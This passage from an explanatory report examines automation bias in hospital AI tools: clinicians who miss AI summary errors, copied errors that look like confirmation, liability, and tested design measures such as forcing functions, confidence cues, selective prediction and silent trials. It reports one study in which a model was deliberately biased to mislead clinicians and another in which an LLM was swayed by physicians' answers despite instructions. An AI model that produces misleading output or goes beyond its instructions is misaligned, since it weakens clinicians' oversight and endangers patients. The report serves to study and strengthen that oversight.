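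The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients, the workload or the mix of referrals may have changed between the periods, and any of these could lower the detection rate. Sánchez therefore classes the result as a signal that needs testing. A fall of that size deserves attention, but one such study can't show how much of it AI caused or how long it lasts.

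The possible loss of skill also has to be weighed against the software's benefit while it is in use. Sánchez reports that it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients. Doctors who always have a reliable tool may find more adenomas than before, even if they would do worse without it. The loss would harm patients when the tool is unavailable or misses something, and on a ward it would also weaken the review meant to catch the tool's errors.

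It is uncertain how far the finding applies to wards. An endoscopist searches a moving image for one kind of object, while a ward doctor has to know where in a record an old diagnosis might appear and whether two notes contradict each other. The ward doctor also has blood tests, colleagues and the patient to correct her. But doctors learn much of their skill with records by writing notes and summaries themselves. When Scout added up doses wrongly, only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes spotted the error. A junior doctor whose software has drafted every discharge summary since her first week may never learn those conventions. A before-and-after study of practising doctors would miss this, because it measures the loss of skills they already had.

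Joe-Ann Fergus, who directs the Massachusetts Nurses Association, says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* that newer clinicians exposed early to AI in triage run a higher risk of losing skills. She offers no data, and her union was in a contract dispute with a large hospital network at the time. Her concern is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it for ward summaries.

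Formal training is unlikely to fill the gap at present. HealthDay (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 American clinicians in which 89% had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training on it. Duke's 11-minute course for Scout can explain the evidence cards, but it is far too short to teach anyone how to read a record.

### How a copied error comes to look like confirmation

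An error missed on the first day becomes harder to catch later, because staff copy it into their own notes. Suppose a registrar reads the overnight summary, which changed the invented woman's "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia", and writes "pneumonia, on antibiotics" in his note. The pharmacist then records an antibiotic for pneumonia, and the nurse repeats the diagnosis in her handover note. The next doctor sees three professionals who appear to agree, although only the admitting doctor assessed the diagnosis, and she was unsure.

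The number of notes is misleading because people rightly treat independent agreement as strong evidence, and copied notes look much the same in the record as independent ones. If three clinicians each examined the woman separately, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly settling on pneumonia, the chance that all three would make that mistake is 0.8%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 20%.

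Copying can defeat automated checks as well as source links. Software that compares claims with the record will find three matching entries and pass the sentence. The false certainty no longer counts as an error, so a hospital that monitors error rates may see them fall even as mistakes spread through the notes. Fresh evidence, such as a scan or an examination by a doctor who does not assume the woman has pneumonia, can still reveal the mistake.

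Doctors copied old notes forward long before they had AI, but software increases the amount of text that enters the record without anyone having composed it. *One note in three* (2026) counts 618 verified failures in notes by three AI scribes already in use. A physician rechecked 21 of them and upheld 20. The researchers warn that this agreement may partly reflect clinicians' readiness to accept whatever a checking tool flags. If so, automation bias can affect audits as well as care.

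An error becomes even harder to correct when the patient moves to another hospital. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* quotes from online discussions among clinicians. One of them, who worked in a rehabilitation unit, had received an AI-generated discharge summary that listed the patient's medicines but gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers or for the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician could not tell whether the patient had had a seizure. The doctor who signed the summary could have looked up the reasons in the record, but the clinician who needed them worked elsewhere.

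A similar omission appeared in the one MedAgentBrief draft that a physician thought likely to cause moderate harm, though investigators later disagreed. According to Stanford University, the draft described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but didn't mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course. The oral antibiotics were a precaution for an unrelated condition. A family doctor who read only that summary could reasonably have thought the infection still needed treatment.

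### Responsibility without control

Staff complain that they answer for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. The doctor who signs a summary or a prescription is accountable for it, even though the supplier chose the model and the hospital set the number of patients. In April 2026 the American Nurses Association convened a think tank on AI in nursing. HIT Consultant, reporting the findings, calls the division of liability between nurse, hospital and developer "dangerously ambiguous" and warns that nurses' licences are at risk when AI influences a decision that goes wrong. The think tank wants nurses to have final authority over care decisions. If nurses lack the time to check the AI's output, that authority would make them responsible for more errors without helping them to prevent them.

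Hospitals can reply that professional review is nothing new. A doctor who prescribes penicillin must check for an allergy whether a colleague or a machine wrote the last note, and colleagues' notes contain many mistakes. The two experts who found 114 unsupported statements in 100 AI summaries found 286 in 100 written by doctors. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the experts checked each summary against only one section of the record, and doctors may have included true information from elsewhere. Even so, it is hard to argue that staff should verify every sentence a machine writes but trust a more error-prone human source.

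Staff have always been responsible for using other people's work with care, but no one expects a registrar to check every line of a colleague's note against the original observations. He relies on the note because his colleague examined the patient, can answer a phone call and is accountable for what she wrote. None of this is true of a language model. A hospital that treats the registrar as the safeguard for AI summaries asks him to check them more thoroughly than he would a colleague's note, usually in less time, since it bought the software to save time.

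Many patients accept medical AI if a doctor can review its decisions, though that review may last 30 seconds. In the West Health-Gallup polling, 56% of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change them, and only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

It would be fairer to judge the registrar by what a competent clinician could have noticed in the time the hospital allowed. He would be responsible for prescribing penicillin if he could have found the allergy with one click. If he prescribed the usual dose because a summary left out the woman's kidney disease, he would share the blame to the extent that he should have looked at her blood results. The hospital and the supplier would be responsible for giving him a summary he could correct only by reading the full record, when the round allowed nine minutes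 per patient.

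## Design measures meant to keep judgement with staff

A hospital can change when and how the software shows its output, so that the registrar is not left with a summary he can correct only by reading the full record. It can also test how staff respond when the output is wrong. Researchers have tried several such measures in experiments, nearly all with written cases instead of ward patients, while others are supported only by argument. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually that they take up clinicians' time or lead them to stop following some correct advice.

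### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce anchoring is to ask clinicians for their own answer before they see the software's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts habitual thinking at the moment of decision, as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis does.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the meals, made suggestions and gave reasons. In one version, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

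When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people who worked without AI. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48% with a forcing step. The three versions of that step did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a half-minute delay.

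Across all the meals, the forcing steps made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. The two averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. They gave 19 more correct answers per 100 wrong suggestions and about five fewer per 100 correct ones. On those figures, a forcing step raises average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time, though this threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off, in which forcing steps reduce reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. A hospital might still accept the loss for decisions where a rare mistake can be fatal.

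When the AI's suggestions were wrong, participants tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chooses a product by asking staff which they prefer could therefore pick the one that misleads staff most.

Results from doctors give less support to having clinicians decide before they see the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then write a synthesis, which set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some physicians answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted the case and their answers into the tool. The others saw the model's analysis before they answered.

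| Order of work | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary sources only | 75% | Not measured separately |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | Does not apply |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first, which is unlikely to be chance. The model alone outscored the physicians, so those who moved towards it usually gained. The trial shows that deciding first can lower scores when the advice is good. The researchers planted no errors, and the trial was not designed to measure how well deciding first protects against bad advice.

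Physicians who decided first also sometimes gave up better answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases). Judging every image alone first did not fully protect the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues either.

In the trial, the physician's answers also influenced the model, although its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them with the case, and 3% of the time when it worked first. A doctor who sees that the AI agrees with her may therefore be reading her own opinion again. A supplier could prevent this by running the model before it receives the doctor's answer and holding back the result. The synthesis also failed to appear in 10% of the cases in which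 the physician went first.

Asking ward staff to decide before they see the software's output suits alerts and suggested doses. A nurse could record how worried she is before a patient's risk colour appears, and a doctor could enter an antibiotic dose before the software shows its own. Deciding first works poorly with a written summary, because a registrar opens one when he does not yet know the patient and has not formed a view. Among physicians who followed the study's instructions, those who answered before seeing the AI's output took about a minute and a half longer per case, which would add half an hour to a round of 20 patients.

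### Explanations that make checking easier

Another measure is to have the software explain its conclusions, so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. In a study published in JAMA in 2023, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), they worked at hospitals in 13 American states. They judged whether a patient's lungs were failing because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time.

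*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Adding a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction, raised the gain to 4.4 points. The researchers also tested models they had deliberately trained to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not reverse this loss, even when they plainly highlighted bone density instead of the lungs.

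A heatmap shows what influenced the model, not whether the patient has pneumonia. If it highlights bones, the clinician still has to work out what that means and then read the X-ray unaided. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for accurate predictions. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be chance.

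Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, while none of the other 24 showed a clear benefit from explaining. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves and had a theory to defend.

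A person can check an AI's claim that a maze has a way out only by solving the maze, unless the AI also draws the route, which takes seconds to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 people in total. A drawn route reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the route on an easy maze saved little effort. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to read and when they earned more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, and that explanations help when checking takes much less effort than doing the task.

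A good explanation of a suggested antibiotic dose would give the kidney result, the date of the blood test and the dosing rule. A doctor could check those in seconds and see from the date whether the result was too old to trust. A list of the factors behind a 12% risk of deterioration is less useful because nobody can verify a forecast at the bedside, though the list might help staff spot a pulse reading from a loose sensor. A source link makes a statement in a summary easy to verify, but it doesn't show what the summary left out. Fok and Weld point out the same limitation with mazes, where a reader can see that a drawn route runs through a wall without learning whether there is another way out.

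### Confidence cues, and what happens when they are wrong

Doctors do not have time to check everything, so software could show them where to look. The simplest cue is the model's own confidence. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the reasons.

A cue from outside the model seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average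 of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is some of the best evidence for any measure here, because the researchers planted errors and used practising physicians. If the cues helped only on the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points over six cases, so the cues may have recovered about half of the loss. That comparison is loose because the trials used different models and participants. The physicians received both cues together, so the traffic light's separate effect is unknown.

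The overall gain does not show how physicians behaved when the light was wrong. A red light on a sound recommendation wastes a few minutes and may lead a doctor to reject good advice. A green light on a flawed one is more dangerous, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. Averaging three ratings can also hide disagreement. If two models rate a recommendation at 90% and the third at 15%, the average is 65%, though the third may be the only one that detected the problem.

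A light that flags errors in ward summaries would probably catch false statements more easily than omissions, because the checking models may never have received the missing fact. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 summaries, 50 contain a false statement and another 50 omit something important. The light is red for 40 of the false statements, 10 of the omissions and 90 of the 900 sound summaries. Without the light, a doctor has time to check 300 summaries and picks them at random. The example assumes that she recognises any error in a summary she checks.

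| | No light | Checks only the red summaries | Checks red, then 160 green ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 300 | 140 | 300 |
| False statements found, of 50 | 15 | 40 | 42 |
| Omissions found, of 50 | 15 | 10 | 17 |

When each summary carries a red or green light, doctors who check only the red ones find more errors in less than half the time than they would without the light, but they miss more omissions. They do better on both if they use the time saved to check green summaries. Busy doctors are unlikely to do this unless the hospital asks them to, which it may not do if it bought the light to save time.

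### Withholding uncertain output

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Engineers have usually tested it in simulations, which assume that a person who receives no prediction will decide as well as they would without the software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Using cases from 45 real patients with failing lungs, clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Everyone treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". The results below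 cover the conditions for which the software had a prediction to withhold.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Having the software defer recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap from unaided work could be due to chance. Deferring almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more when the software deferred than when they worked without it. Jabbour and colleagues note that for patients with failing lungs, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

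When the software showed no score for a condition, the clinicians seem to have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to tick a box beforehand to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Habit may also contribute, since staff on most wards learn to take the absence of an alert as good news.

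A missing estimate can be a reason for more concern. Suppose software gives no estimate when its figure falls between 30% and 70%. If it gives none for a clot on the lung, which perhaps 5% of similar patients have, its figure is at least 30%, and the doctor should be more worried about a clot than before she looked. The software could convey this with the message "possible clot: the software cannot rule it out". It could also require the doctor to enter her own decision for each withheld item. Neither option has had a test like this one.

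The experiment also tested selective prediction under easier conditions than a hospital would offer. The researchers knew each patient's confirmed diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Ward software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would let some errors through and withhold correct ones more often.

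### Limits on what a summary may contain

Designers can also restrict what the software writes. Four restrictions come up often: quoting the record word for word, stating what data are missing, listing competing diagnoses side by side and leaving out recommendations. No published ward trial has tested whether clinicians catch more errors with any of these restrictions than without it, so the evidence for each is indirect.

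Quotation has the best support. According to Fok and Weld, most highlighted text does little for decisions, but an exact passage from a trusted source can let a reader verify the answer to a factual question. Duke's team took a similar approach to medicines, telling Scout to copy doses instead of calculating them. If the summary of the invented woman's admission quoted "probable pneumonia, clot on the lung not excluded", her registrar would see the doubt without opening the note. But the software still selects what to quote, and could stop the quotation after "pneumonia". The ward notes may also be unreliable, since a colleague may have copied an error from an earlier summary. Quotations take longer to read than a paraphrase, and a dozen of them in different doctors' shorthand might be harder to follow.

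If a summary listed missing data, such as "no outside letters received" or "last kidney test three days ago", a doctor would know where to look. The FDA recommends alerting users to missing data, but in the selective prediction experiment, clinicians took a plainly announced gap as reassurance. Naming a specific gap may work better than "the model defers to you", because the doctor can check the source. But if the list of gaps is the same for every patient, staff will soon stop reading it.

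Showing several possible diagnoses lets clinicians compare them. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a randomised study of such a list at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Physicians had two minutes for each of 16 written cases, and half the physicians also received a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a further analysis, reports that 22 physicians took part and that the list lacked the correct diagnosis in 8 of the 16 cases. The study compared a list with no list, so it cannot show whether ten possibilities mislead doctors less than one confident answer would. Everett and colleagues' synthesis also displayed diagnoses side by side, but physicians in both groups could see it, so its separate effect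 is unknown.

Software that makes no recommendations can still influence a clinician's decision. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, asked 16 health professionals to review a year of invented blood pressure, sleep and activity data, with language model summaries alongside some of the charts. The participants then questioned a chat tool set up to give no clinical recommendations. The summaries still anchored how people explored the data. The researchers did not plant errors or measure over-reliance, but the result fits the case of the registrar who prescribes the wrong dose after reading a summary in which every sentence is true.

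### Silent trials

Hospitals can test software before anyone sees its output. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs in the background on current patients without influencing their care. In *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, Kildal (2026), an intensive care doctor in Stockholm, calls this a key first step before use on patients.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports such a trial at GOSH, a children's hospital, from January to June 2024. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them each month with the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation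 that kept its AI in shadow mode for the same reason. The evaluators used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

Silent trials are useful because a model can perform worse on a hospital's own data than in its developers' tests. They can measure accuracy, speed and compatibility with the hospital's systems, and reveal how the software fails. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that they cannot directly establish whether the software saves time or changes decisions. Nobody reads the output during a silent trial, so the trial also cannot show whether clinicians would notice errors.

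A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the software's output, lets a hospital measure how often they are right on their own, including in cases where the software is wrong. Most automation bias studies lack this figure. The hospital can use it to work out how accurate the software has to be before it improves care. Accuracy is simpler to check for a prediction of a child's length of stay than for a written summary, because the actual length is known once the child goes home. Finding the errors in 200 summaries means reading 200 records, which takes about 40 hours at 12 minutes each.

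The practice of running silent trials varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that met its criteria. The studies used different terms and gave different reasons for running silent trials. There are no formal guidelines, but an international project called CANAIRI is writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. CANAIRI's leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

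### Measuring and training the reviewers

A hospital could test whether staff catch errors by planting some in the summaries and counting how many staff report. Researchers do this in experiments, but there is no published evidence on doing it routinely on wards. If one summary in 200 contained a planted error and the hospital produced 500 summaries a day, it would have 100 planted errors in 40 days. If staff caught half of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be about 27% to 73%, so the method can assess a hospital or a large department but not an individual doctor.

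An error planted in a summary to test staff could reach a patient. The software could reveal a false allergy as soon as the doctor closes the summary, but by then she may have told the nurse about it. Leaving out a patient's kidney disease is worse, because the test ends only when she prescribes the wrong dose. Hospitals could avoid this risk by testing staff on old records in short practice sessions, but staff would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual.

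Overrides are easy to log, because the software can record each time someone rejects its suggestion. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI advice before it enters the record, that interfaces make disagreement easy and that hospitals audit the errors. These recommendations rest on arguments about one kind of laboratory diagnosis, not on test results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for feedback channels and clear ownership but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

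An override rate is hard to interpret without checking who was right. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 dose suggestions, 50 of them wrong. Staff on one ward reject the 50 wrong suggestions, while staff on the other reject 50 good ones and follow every wrong one. Both wards have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, a hospital would need a pharmacist to review a sample of both accepted and rejected suggestions. Override logs also don't capture omissions, since a doctor cannot override a fact that the summary never mentioned. Requiring a written reason only for disagreement also discourages staff from disagreeing.

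Training is the most common remedy but one of the least tested. The 2025 trial of AI-trained physicians had no untrained group for comparison. The selective prediction experiment compared how often clinicians left out needed treatments when the AI gave no prediction and when they worked without AI. The rate was 2 percentage points higher in the first case for clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work, and 13 points higher for other clinicians. Learning from such tools may explain the gap, but the 78 experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching people about their biases beforehand.

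### The measures compared

The evidence is most direct for explanations, confidence cues and withholding, because researchers compared clinicians with and without each measure on cases with known software errors.

| Measure | Error it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Commission, and omission if staff already know the patient | Less over-reliance among the public; no advantage over seeing AI first among 70 physicians, without planted errors | Perhaps 1.5 minutes per case, and some good advice lost |
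| Explanations | Commission | Heatmaps did not undo an 11.3-point loss; explanations that made checking easy helped in mazes | Reading time, and possibly more misplaced trust |
| Confidence cues | Mainly commission | 7.6 points better among 72 physicians with planted errors | False reassurance when the cue is wrong |
| Withholding uncertain output | Commission | Unneeded treatments back to normal among 259 clinicians, but more missed treatments than without AI | Clinicians may read silence as reassurance |
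| Verbatim quotation | Commission, and lost uncertainty | Indirect, from factual questions | Longer summaries |
| Stated gaps in the data | Omission | Untested on wards | Staff may ignore the notice or take it as reassurance |
| Competing diagnoses | Commission, and lost uncertainty | Not tested against a single answer | More to read, including wrong possibilities |
| No recommendation | Commission | Summaries still anchored 16 professionals | Loses useful advice |
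| Silent trial | Errors in the software, before use | 75 published examples; cannot test reviewers | Months of delay and staff time to check the output |
| Planted errors | Measures both | Used in experiments; none published from routine ward use | Risk to patients, or an artificial setting |
| Override logs | Measures some commission | Little evidence from practice | Review time, and extra work for those who disagree |
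| Training | Both | No comparison with untrained staff on planted errors; experienced users coped better with silence | Hours away from patients |
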